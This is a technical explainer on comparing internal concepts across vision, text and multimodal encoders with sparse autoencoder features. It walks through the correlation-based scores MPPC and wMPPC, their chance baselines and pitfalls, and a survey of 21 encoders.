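# Comparing Internal Concepts Across Vision, Text and Multimodal Encoders with Sparse Autoencoder Features

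## Encoders, sparse autoencoders and what it means to share a concept

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or text into vectors (lists of unlabeled numbers) and transforms them layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the encoder's vectors. It splits each vector into a few parts from a large set, and people can label most of these parts by looking at the inputs that activate them. Researchers have recently begun to use SAEs to compare encoders, for instance to test whether a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text both represent giraffes or kitchens.

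Researchers were asking whether different models learn the same concepts before they used sparse autoencoders to study the question. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that analogous features form across models and tasks, a claim they described as deliberately speculative. A later and stronger version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, holds that models of different kinds converge on one representation as they improve.

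### Three kinds of encoder

Almost all the encoders in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, which are square patches for an image and words or word fragments (tokens) for text. It keeps one vector per piece, and each layer updates that vector with information from the other pieces. Many transformers add an extra piece with no content of its own, the class (CLS) token, whose vector serves as a summary of the whole input.

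DINOv2 is a vision-only encoder from Meta. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it on 142 million curated images without captions. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph, and the student's class token must yield the same output as the teacher's. The student must also match the teacher's output for patches that are hidden from the student but not from the teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the training targets come from the network itself. A vision transformer trained to predict ImageNet labels also counts as vision-only, although a list of category names is arguably a limited form of text.

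BERT is a text encoder from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence actually followed another. The training data was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with no images.

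CLIP, from OpenAI, is a vision-language model (VLM) and has one encoder for images and another for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The method is contrastive training, and it works on a batch of N pairs at a time. Each encoder produces one vector per input, and a linear map carries that vector into a joint space where every vector has length 1. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image *i* with every caption *j*, which gives an N × N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. For image *i* the loss is

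$$-\log \frac{e^{c\,s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{c\,s_{ij}}}$$

where *c* is a scaling factor learned in training. The same formula applies to each caption against all the images, and the final loss averages the two directions. It falls as true pairs move together and false pairs move apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every step set those against more than a billion false pairings.

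CLIP's image and text encoders share no layers. Training links them only through their final vectors, so a concept that both represent at the output need not appear in matching form in their middle layers. Even at the output, image and text vectors occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap.

Training an image encoder with captions may limit what it learns in some ways and broaden it in others. Oquab and colleagues argue that a caption only approximates what is in a picture, so training guided by text may lose fine visual detail. Radford and colleagues stress that language can express, and therefore supervise, a far wider set of visual concepts than a fixed list of labels. DINOv2 and CLIP were also trained on different images, so a difference between them need not come from the captions.

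### Why neurons are poor units of comparison

Comparing encoders neuron by neuron is difficult because one neuron, a single coordinate of a layer's vector, often responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property shared by cats and cars and found none. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and text models have them too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes neurons in the early layers of language transformers as often extremely polysemantic.

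This makes it hard to compare models neuron by neuron. Suppose a neuron in an image encoder fires for cellphones and rulers, and a neuron in a text encoder fires for cellphones and court cases. Both networks represent cellphones, but the two neurons look like a poor match because they agree on only some of their inputs. *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) cites earlier work that found only 1–5% of neurons in common between copies of the language model GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. The low figure could mean that the models differ, or merely that neurons are the wrong unit to compare.

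One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more concepts than that has to use overlapping directions, and each neuron then contributes to many concepts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this helps only if each concept is rare, because overlapping directions interfere when many are active at once. Rarity may also make the directions recoverable, because if every vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, an algorithm that searches for such sums may recover the set.

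### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE carries out that search with two linear maps and a rule between them. Let *x* be the vector of *d* numbers that an encoder produces at some layer for one token or patch. With *F* as the number of features, the TopK version computes

$$f = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b), \qquad z = \text{TopK}(f), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The first step gives each of the *F* features a value. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the result *z* is the code. The last step multiplies each surviving value by that feature's own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of *x*. The vector *b* is a learned offset. Training adjusts *b* and both matrices to minimise the reconstruction loss

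$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Suppose five features have values 0.1, 2.3, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and *k* is 2. TopK keeps the two largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the code is 0, 2.3, 0, 0.9, 0. The SAE then rebuilds the vector as 2.3 times the second direction plus 0.9 times the fourth, plus the offset.

Real sizes are larger. The large version of BERT has 1,024 numbers per token at each layer. Cornet and colleagues use an expansion factor of 8, which gives eight times as many features as dimensions, or 8,192, and they set *k* to 32. Each vector of 1,024 unlabelled numbers becomes a list of 32 active features, about 0.4% of those available. The full set of 8,192 directions is the SAE's dictionary. Papers also call a feature a latent, an atom, a neuron of the SAE or simply a concept. It helps to reserve "concept" for the meaning that a person later assigns to a feature.

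Earlier SAEs, including those of Cunningham and colleagues, used a penalty on the sum of all feature values instead of a TopK rule. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty shrinks every active value towards zero and that its strength must be tuned to reach a desired sparsity. TopK sets the number of active features directly. This is its main attraction for comparing models, because the number is then the same for every encoder, even when their activations have quite different distributions. Choosing *k* still takes judgement. Cornet and colleagues chose 32 because it was the smallest power of two that left no dead features (features that never activate) for one CLIP image encoder, and then used it for every other model.

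An SAE can have a low reconstruction loss even if its features mean nothing. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited features and a *k* of 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own direction, but would reveal no structure. Researchers therefore test meaning separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are, using DINOv2 to measure similarity. In CLIP's last layer, about 90% of the features of an SAE no wider than the layer scored better than the original neurons. People asked to pick the more coherent of two sets of images agreed with the score 82.8% of the time.

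The evidence for text is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and then predict, from the description alone, where it would activate. SAE features scored clearly higher than neurons in the early layers of a small language model, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the automatic scoring may be partly to blame, since features near the output can be easier to explain by their effects than by their inputs. Even so, labels on late text features are less trustworthy than labels on image features. A broader survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists other failure modes of SAEs, including duplicated features and features that change with the random seed used in training.

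### Comparing an image feature with a text feature

A researcher can run two image encoders on the same photographs and check which features activate together. An image encoder and a text encoder cannot be given the same inputs, because one takes pixels and the other takes words. The twelfth coordinate of one encoder's vectors also has no relation to the twelfth coordinate of the other's, and the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary.

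Paired data gets round this. COCO, a standard collection, supplies 118,287 images with captions written by people. The image encoder processes each image, the text encoder processes its caption, and every feature on either side becomes a column of 118,287 numbers, one per pair. Row 500 in both columns refers to the same scene, so the columns are comparable even though no single input ever went through both networks. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which for an image feature *f* and a text feature *g* is

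$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\mu_f)(g-\mu_g)\right]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_g}$$

with μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation over the pairs. It reaches 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and lies near 0 when they have no linear relation.

An invented case with five pairs shows what the measure picks up. Pairs 1 and 4 are photographs of giraffes.

| Pair | Image feature | Text feature, both captions name the giraffe | Text feature, caption 4 says only "animals by a tree" |
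|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation falls from above 0.99 in the first case to about 0.75 in the second because one caption is vaguer, even though the encoders are the same. A cross-modal correlation therefore depends on both the encoders and the captions, and a low value may only mean that people seldom mention what the image feature detects.

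Comparing encoders also requires choosing which vectors to use. An image yields one vector per patch and a caption one per token, with no given pairing between patches and words. Cornet and colleagues train their SAEs on every patch and token but compare features only on one summary vector per input, such as the class token's vector or, in CLIP's text encoder, the vector at the end-of-text marker. This solution is practical, but a feature for a small detail may be active on a patch and absent from the summary. BERT is particularly awkward because Devlin and colleagues warn that its class-token vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning on a particular task. A weak match with BERT could therefore reflect a poor summary rather than missing concepts.

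Cornet and colleagues also record feature values before TopK so that they don't miss any features. Their correlations therefore include many small values that are not used to reconstruct the vector.

### Three meanings of "do they share concepts?"

Correlation on paired data tests whether features co-vary over the same inputs. It requires only the models' activations and gives a result for each feature. Researchers often summarise these results by averaging each feature's highest correlation with any feature in the other model. This score is called MPPC, or wMPPC when strongly active features count for more. However, correlation can match features for different concepts that tend to appear together. If nearly every photograph of skis in a dataset also shows snow, an image feature for snow will match a text feature for skis.

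**Can one model's code rebuild the other's activations?** Here the researcher takes the code $z_A$ that model A produces for an input, passes it through a decoder for model B, and measures the distance from B's real activation vector $x_B$:

$$\lVert x_B - (W_B\,z_A + b_B) \rVert^2$$

The result can differ from the correlation test's. If A has one feature for dogs and B has separate features for terriers, hounds and poodles, no single pair matches well, but A's feature still helps to reconstruct what B's three have in common. Conversely, a few prominent features can match closely even though A's code can't reconstruct the rest of B's vector.

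**Does changing the feature have the same effect in both?** Co-variation and rebuilding test what the activations contain, but the network may not use all of it. Testing what it uses requires an intervention. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that activates on apostrophes, and the language model's prediction of a following "s" dropped more than any other. Pach and colleagues intervened on CLIP's image encoder inside LLaVA, a system that passes image vectors to a language model. By fixing one SAE feature at a chosen value for every patch, they could insert its concept into LLaVA's written answer or suppress it. Each of these experiments covers a single system. Showing that two models share a concept in this sense would require matching interventions in both, with effects that can be compared. This is hard to do for encoders because they output a vector, and the effect shows only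 in the classifier or language model that uses it.

A positive answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, and existing studies divide roughly along the same lines. Some researchers train a separate dictionary for each model and correlate the features. Others train one dictionary for several models, so that a single code has to reconstruct the activations of every model. A third group works in the joint space of a VLM such as CLIP and sorts its features by whether images, texts or both activate them. A fourth group passes image features into a language model and looks for where they start to resemble the features the model already uses for text.

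## Measuring overlap by correlating separately trained dictionaries

Before researchers correlated SAE features across models, they correlated single neurons, and the current scores inherit much of their design from that work.

### Matching single neurons

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for units that an image generator shares with other vision models. They generated 1,600 images, recorded where in each image every unit was active, and measured the distance between these activation maps for all pairs of units from two models. A pair counted as a match only if each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours. A Rosetta neuron is a unit of the generator that has such a match in every other model. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) follows Rosetta neurons across model sizes in language and in vision, but matches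 units only between models of the same modality.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used Pearson correlation and dropped the requirement that matches be mutual. They ran five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models.

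A maximum over thousands of candidates can be fairly high even when nothing special matches. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed a second maximum, in which random mixtures of a layer's neurons took the place of the neurons themselves. The mixtures carry the same information as the layer, but no single mixture has any special role in the network. Subtracting gives the excess correlation of neuron *i*, averaged over the other copies *m* in the set *M*:

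$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

where ρ is a correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ one with a random mixture. In a medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5, a cut-off that Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. In the small version the share was 4.16%. They had chosen the most favourable conditions they could, so the overlap between models that also differ in architecture or data should be lower still.

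Unlike most neurons, the few that did match were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. SAE features behave like this by design, so they are promising units for the same test.

### From neurons to features

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) made that change in *Towards Universality* and named the resulting score max pairwise Pearson correlation, or MPPC. They compared two small language models, Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which reads text in order and carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a transformer's neurons, so Wang and colleagues needed units that exist in both designs.

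They trained one SAE after every block, which gave 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, each with 24,576 features. Both models then processed the same million tokens. Because the two share a tokenizer, every row of feature values refers to the same token in both models, and there is no need for paired data. The score of feature *i* in source model A is its best correlation with any feature *j* in target model B, and MPPC is the plain average over A's *m* features:

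$$\rho_i^{A\to B} = \max_j\, r\left(f_i^A, f_j^B\right), \qquad \text{MPPC}^{A\to B} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^{A\to B}$$

The maximum runs over every layer of the target, so each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidates in Mamba. Wang and colleagues also ran several reference comparisons:

| Source and target | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia features, random SAE of matching size and sparsity | 99% chance of an average below 0.196 |
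| Pythia neurons, nearest equivalent units in Mamba | 0.291 |
| Pythia features, Mamba features | 0.681 |
| Pythia features, features of a second Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Pythia features, features of a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

Most of the gap between 0.681 and a perfect score of 1 appears without any change in architecture. Retraining the SAEs on the same model lowers the score to 0.806, and retraining the model as well lowers it to 0.725. Switching to Mamba lowers it by only another 0.044. For more than 60% of Pythia features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia. When Wang and colleagues used TopK SAEs, all three scores fell but their order stayed the same: 0.643 for Mamba, 0.680 for the retrained Pythia and 0.726 for the retrained SAEs.

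Matched features also tended to be at the same relative depth. A feature in layer *l* of Pythia's 12 layers usually best matched a feature near layer 2*l* of Mamba's 24.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. When Wang and colleagues inspected the matched pairs, correlations near 1 mostly belonged to very simple features, such as one that activates on a single token. A pair for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.830, while a pair for titles and kinds of intellectual work had only 0.355, although the two features' themes clearly overlap. Two features for a broad concept can share a theme but activate most strongly on different examples. GPT-4o's ratings of feature complexity showed the same trend. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

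A Pythia feature with only a weak match in Mamba might be absent from Mamba, or it might be a broad concept that Mamba represents with different emphasis. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish these cases, so they could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

### Weighting features by their activity

MPPC gives a feature that hardly ever activates the same say as one that is active in half the dataset. Cornet and colleagues carried the score over to image and text encoders and changed this. They hypothesise that features that are active often and strongly matter more to a comparison, and they weight each source feature by its total activation over the dataset *D*:

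$$S_i^A = \sum_{x \in D} f_i^A(x), \qquad \text{wMPPC}^{A\to B} = \frac{\sum_i S_i^A\,\rho_i^{A\to B}}{\sum_i S_i^A}$$

Suppose a source encoder has three features:

| Feature | Total activation | Best correlation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 10 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

MPPC is 0.8 / 3, or 0.27. The weighted score is higher, at 3.7 / 10, or 0.37, because the most active feature is also the best matched.

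Cornet and colleagues support weighting with two measurements. For the image encoder of a large CLIP model, the standard deviation of the weights is 1.91 times their mean, so features differ widely in how active they are. In the comparison of CLIP with SigLIP2, another VLM, a feature's weight and its best correlation are correlated at 0.36, so more active features tend to be better shared.

These two numbers determine how much the weighting changes the result. The weighted score is the mean of the product *Sρ* divided by the mean of *S*. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so

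$$\text{wMPPC} - \text{MPPC} = \frac{\text{Cov}(S,\rho)}{\mu_S} = r_{S\rho}\cdot\frac{\sigma_S}{\mu_S}\cdot\sigma_\rho$$

With the reported values, the first two factors multiply to 0.36 × 1.91, or about 0.69. If the best correlations had a standard deviation of 0.15, weighting would raise the score by about 0.10. That is a large shift for a measure whose cross-modal values are often near 0.2, so MPPC and wMPPC figures from different papers are not comparable. The 0.36 shows that the choice of weights affects the score, but not that active features are more important.

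The number of correlations looks forbidding. A large encoder has 24 layers with 8,192 features each, 196,608 in all, and a comparison of two such encoders involves almost 39 billion pairs, each with 118,287 rows on COCO. Cornet and colleagues reduce the job to one matrix multiplication. They subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which turns the Pearson correlation into a dot product:

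$$r(f,g) = \frac{1}{L}\,\tilde{f}\cdot\tilde{g}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{L}\,\tilde{F}_A^{\top}\tilde{F}_B$$

Here *L* is the number of pairs, and the columns of $\tilde{F}_A$ and $\tilde{F}_B$ are the standardised features. Entry (*i*, *j*) of *R* is the correlation of feature *i* in A with feature *j* in B. The largest value in row *i* is feature *i*'s score from A to B, and the largest value in column *j* is feature *j*'s score from B to A. The full matrix would not fit in a graphics card's memory, but it can be computed block by block. The computation took about ten minutes for all layers on one Nvidia A100, and about one second for the last layer of each model.

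### Finding features that one group of models shares and another lacks

An average says how much two encoders overlap but not in what. Cornet and colleagues therefore also score individual features. Their Comparative Sharedness is high when a feature of model M has a good match in model A and a poor one in model B:

$$\Delta_i^{M\to A,B} = S_i^M\,(\rho_A - \rho_B)(\rho_A + \rho_B)$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the feature's best correlations with A and with B. The difference measures how much better the match with A is. The sum favours features that match something well, since a gap between two poor matches means little. Multiplied out, the brackets give $\rho_A^2 + \rho_A\rho_B - \rho_B\rho_A - \rho_B^2$. The middle terms cancel, and

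$$\Delta_i^{M\to A,B} = S_i^M\left(\rho_A^2 - \rho_B^2\right)$$

A squared correlation is the share of one variable's variance that a linear function of the other explains. Apart from the weight, the score is therefore the share of variance that the best match in A explains minus the share that the best match in B explains.

A feature with a total activation of 5 and best correlations of 0.6 with A and 0.2 with B scores 5 × (0.36 − 0.04), or 1.6. A feature with the same activation but best correlations of 0.4 and 0 scores 5 × (0.16 − 0), or 0.8, even though the gap between its correlations is also 0.4.

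For groups of models, Cornet and colleagues use the weakest match in the group G that should share the feature and the strongest match in the group H that should lack it:

$$\Delta_i^{M\to G,H} = S_i^M\left(\left(\min_{g\in G}\rho_g\right)^2 - \left(\max_{h\in H}\rho_h\right)^2\right)$$

If the correlations are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in G and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in H, a feature with a total activation of 5 scores 5 × (0.25 − 0.09), or 0.8. If any one of the correlations in G were 0.3 instead, the score would be zero, however high the others were. Adding a model to either group can lower a feature's positive score but never raise it, so scores for groups of different sizes are not comparable.

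Comparative Sharedness partly avoids the problem that stopped Wang and colleagues. Broad concepts tend to have weaker correlations in both A and B, and the subtraction removes some of this shared effect. Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's match in the second Pythia from its match in Mamba for the same reason.

Weighting by total activation can also rank a feature highly just because it is very active, since activations vary widely. A feature with a total activation of 50 and correlations of 0.35 and 0.30 scores 50 × (0.1225 − 0.09), or about 1.63. That is slightly more than the first feature above, although its two matches are almost equally good. Cornet and colleagues examine the top 1% of features, which will always contain 81 of the 8,192 even if the groups don't really differ. Reporting $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ next to each score would help.

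### What counts as a high score

Cornet and colleagues measured a more realistic scale for judging wMPPC than the maximum correlation of 1, against which a score of 0.2 looks poor. On COCO, two SAEs trained on the same CLIP image encoder scored 0.5854. When they shuffled the features across images, so that corresponding rows no longer referred to the same picture, the score fell to 0.0125.

SAEs trained from different seeds learn partly different features, as Paulo and Belrose found in language models, so the upper figure is far below 1 even though both SAEs decompose the same vectors. A score of 0.2 between an image encoder and a text encoder is therefore about a third of the way from the floor to this practical ceiling.

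The ceiling applies only to a base-sized CLIP encoder on COCO. In the survey by Cornet and colleagues, some pairs of different encoders score above it on other data, up to 0.732 for two text encoders on captions from the web. Expressing a score as a share of the ceiling therefore requires measuring the ceiling again for that encoder, dataset and choice of layers.

The floor can be derived as well as measured. If two features are unrelated and their values are roughly normally distributed, their correlation over *L* pairs varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{L}$. With *N* independent candidates in the target, all of them stay below *x* with probability

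$$P\left(\max_j r_j \le x\right) = \Phi\left(x\sqrt{L}\right)^N$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to one half and solving for *x* gives the typical best match among unrelated features. For *N* = 8,192, $x\sqrt{L}$ comes to 3.76, and the average of the maximum is slightly higher, about 3.8. The chance level is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{3.8}{\sqrt{L}}$$

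For a target with 24 layers and 196,608 features, the 3.8 rises to about 4.5. Applied to the three datasets that Cornet and colleagues use, the formula gives these values:

| Dataset | Pairs | Chance level, one layer | Chance level, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 118,287 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Subset of Laion-2B (images and captions from the web) | 61,642 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| Oxford-102 Flowers (captioned photographs of flowers) | 8,189 | 0.042 | 0.050 |

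The chance level depends much more on the size of the dataset than on the number of candidate features. It rises by less than a fifth when the target has 24 times as many features, but nearly quadruples when there are one-fourteenth as many pairs. On COCO, the chance level is negligible next to a score of 0.2, but on Flowers, a score of 0.08 is only about twice what unrelated features would produce. A difference of a few hundredths between the two datasets may come from sample size alone.

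The measured floor of 0.0125 falls within the calculated range of 0.011 to 0.013. The agreement would be worse for very sparse values, because when two features are each active on only a handful of inputs, a few coincidences can produce a high correlation and the normal approximation fails.

Wang and colleagues' results with a random SAE suggest how much the choice of baseline matters. For their million tokens, the formula predicts a chance level of about 0.005, but their baseline averages could come close to 0.2. Sparsity may explain part of the gap, and the lack of shuffling probably explains another part. A random SAE applied to real activations still picks up some of the text's content, which will correlate with real features. Shuffling tests whether two encoders are related at all, while a random SAE provides the harder and more relevant test of whether the trained features match better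 than arbitrary directions would.

Cornet and colleagues also give a significance test, in which the probability that unrelated features produce a best correlation above 0.3 is about $10^{-206}$ with 10,000 samples and 8,192 candidates. This rules out coincidence, but features for different concepts can still match if the concepts often appear together, as snow and skis do.

### Where the measure can mislead

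The score from A to B averages over A's features and the score from B to A averages over B's, so the two can differ. Cornet and colleagues regard this asymmetry as useful. If A's features have good matches in B but B's features lack good matches in A, B may represent things that A doesn't, and a symmetric average would hide this difference.

Other causes can produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues found an average of 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba and 0.74 from Mamba to Pythia. They attribute the gap mainly to Mamba's larger share of layers with simple features, which match more easily. Mamba's higher score as a source therefore comes from its mix of features and isn't evidence that Pythia represents more concepts. An encoder with many meaningless features would also score low as a source, whatever concepts it represented.

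**Several source features can have the same best match.** Nothing in the formula removes a target feature once it has been matched. Suppose an image encoder has ten features for ten breeds of dog, each active on 1% of images, and a text encoder has one feature for dogs in general, active on 10%. If the features simply switch on and off, the correlation between a breed with frequency *p* and the whole category with frequency *q* is

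$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.30$$

All ten breed features get a score of 0.30, although the text encoder has no feature for any breed. That is higher than many cross-modal scores in the literature. An average of 0.2 or 0.3 can therefore occur when two encoders share only coarse categories. The mutual matching that Dravid and colleagues used for neurons would reject most of these pairs, because the dog feature has only a few nearest neighbours. Allowing each target feature only one partner would be stricter still.

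**A larger target dictionary offers more candidate matches.** The table shows that chance contributes little, but a larger dictionary can also contain real features that fit better. Cornet and colleagues use a fixed expansion factor, so wider encoders get larger dictionaries. Deeper encoders also have more layers to search when the comparison covers all of them. When Wang and colleagues doubled the size of their dictionaries, the average from Pythia to Mamba rose from 0.681 to 0.701. This modest increase can't be attributed to the larger target alone, because both dictionaries grew.

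**The recorded values are not sparse.** Cornet and colleagues use feature values from before TopK, while Wang and colleagues correlated values after setting negative ones to zero. Using the values from before TopK makes correlations easier to estimate, because after TopK with *k* = 32, an average feature in a dictionary of 8,192 would be active on only about 460 of the COCO images and just 32 of the Flowers images.

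But before TopK, a feature's value is only a weighted sum of the encoder's activations. Two such values can correlate because of weak variation across thousands of images, even if the few images that activate each feature most strongly have little in common. People label features by looking at those top images, so the label and the correlation may rest on different parts of the data. Sparsity affects these values only through training, by determining which weighted sums the SAE learns.

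Negative values could also cause problems with the weights. Cornet and colleagues' formula for a feature's value doesn't remove negative numbers, so the total $S_i$ could be below zero. If the third weight in the earlier example were −4 instead of 1, wMPPC would be (3.0 + 0.6 − 0.4) / 5, or 0.64, which is higher than any of the three correlations it is supposed to average. Comparative Sharedness would fail worse, because a negative weight reverses its sign. A feature with a total of −5 that matches A at 0.2 and B at 0.6 would score +1.6 and appear among the features best shared with A.

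The code may avoid this by setting negative values to zero before adding them up. The published equations don't include that step, so anyone who reimplements the two scores from the paper should add it or check that no total is negative.

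## A survey of 21 encoders

Earlier studies used SAE features to compare two or three models at a time, all of one modality. Cornet and colleagues used wMPPC to compare 21 encoders of images and text, and their appendix gives the score for every pair. Some of the survey's conclusions hold in one setting and reverse in another, so the individual scores are worth reading alongside the averages.

### Encoders, dictionaries and inputs

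The survey covers ten large encoders and their base-sized versions. The large image encoders have a little over 300 million parameters and the base ones about 90 million.

| Model | Encoders | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | image and text | 400 million image-caption pairs, unreleased |
| DFN | image and text | 2 billion image-text pairs filtered from 12.8 billion |
| SigLIP2 | image and text | WebLI, a collection of web images and their descriptions |
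| DINOv2 | image | 142 million images without captions |
| ViT | image | ImageNet-21k, images with category labels |
| BERT | text | books and Wikipedia |
| DeBERTa | text | books, Wikipedia, other web text and stories |

DFN is a CLIP-like model trained on image-text pairs filtered from a much larger web collection. SigLIP2 has by far the largest training set, WebLI. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), it contains 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts (web pages' descriptions of images) in 109 languages. DeBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

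The 21st encoder, MambaVision, is an image encoder trained on ImageNet labels. It combines attention with Mamba's running-state layers. Its stages don't correspond to transformer blocks, so Cornet and colleagues used only its last layer, and only on COCO.

They trained one SAE after every transformer block of each of the other encoders, with the same expansion factor, *k* and learning rate throughout. For CLIP, the last-layer vectors therefore come from just before the linear map into its joint space.

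Cornet and colleagues ran the already trained encoders on three sets of image-text pairs: COCO, the subset of Laion-2B whose images were still online, and Oxford-102 Flowers. For each set, they trained new SAEs on the encoders' activations and correlated the features over the same pairs. The encoders' weights stayed fixed, so a lower score on Laion than on COCO is not evidence that pretraining on web captions reduces sharing.

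Studying the effect of pretraining data requires encoders that differ only in that data. The large CLIP and DFN image encoders come closest, since they have the same architecture and a similar training method. At the last layer on COCO, each scores an average of 0.195 against the five large text encoders. Training DFN on five times as many pairs, filtered for quality, made no visible difference to this measure, although one comparison can't rule out an effect.

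### Average overlap within and across modalities

Ten encoders give 90 directed pairs. These are the averages for the large models on COCO, with the source named first:

| | Image to image | Text to text | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.463 | 0.367 | 0.204 | 0.168 |
| Last layer only | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.213 | 0.173 |

With all layers included, modality matters far more than shared training. CLIP's image encoder scores 0.486 against DINOv2, which was trained without captions, but only 0.209 against CLIP's text encoder. SigLIP2's two encoders score 0.171 from image to text and 0.050 from text to image. DINOv2 and BERT share no training but score higher than the SigLIP2 pair, at 0.233 and 0.177.

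The gap between modalities narrows at the last layer, where the image-to-image average is only about a quarter higher than the image-to-text average. Across all layers, it is more than twice as high. For some pairs, the usual pattern is reversed, and features match better across modalities than within one. For example, CLIP's text features match SigLIP2's image encoder (0.284) better than they match its text encoder (0.192).

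The text-to-image averages are lower than the image-to-text averages partly because the features of SigLIP2's text encoder match almost nothing on the image side. Without that encoder, the last-layer averages rise to 0.232 from image to text and 0.204 from text to image.

### Where in the network the overlap lies

When Cornet and colleagues restricted the comparison to the last layer, same-modality scores dropped sharply while cross-modal scores held steady or rose slightly. They infer that models of different modalities share features mostly in the last layer.

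The result supports a weaker claim, that last-layer features match across modalities at least as well as features in general. The all-layer score averages over source features from every layer and searches every target layer for their matches, while the last-layer score uses only the last layer on each side. Removing candidates can't raise a feature's best correlation, so the average could hold steady only if last-layer features matched at least this well.

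Earlier layers could still account for most of the sharing. If the last of 24 layers has one twenty-fourth of the total activation and its features average 0.30, the other 23 layers would have to average 0.20 to produce an overall score of 0.204. That result would change if late layers held most of the total activation, so answering the question would require knowing each layer's share.

The pattern is also weaker outside the main setting:

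| Inputs and model size | Image to text, all layers | Image to text, last | Text to image, all layers | Text to image, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, large | 0.204 | 0.213 | 0.168 | 0.173 |
| COCO, base | 0.225 | 0.222 | 0.178 | 0.176 |
| Laion, large | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| Flowers, large | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.166 |

On Laion, both cross-modal averages fall at the last layer, while on Flowers one falls and the other rises. Even for large models on COCO, four of the five text encoders match DINOv2 less well when only its last layer is available. BERT's score against DINOv2 falls from 0.177 to 0.136, so some of the best matches for BERT's features are probably in other layers of the two networks.

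Cornet and colleagues also compared layers within CLIP. They trained two SAEs on every layer of each CLIP encoder, then scored the first SAE from each layer against the second SAE from every layer. In the image encoder, scores were highest among the early layers, and a layer matched well only with layers at a similar depth. In the text encoder, every pair of layers scored about the same. Cornet and colleagues infer that the most semantic image features should be in the last layer.

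This experiment shows that CLIP's image features change with depth, but it can't identify the layer closest to text because it uses no image-text pairs. It also gives no reason to single out the last layer of the text encoder, since that layer's features resemble those of all the other layers.

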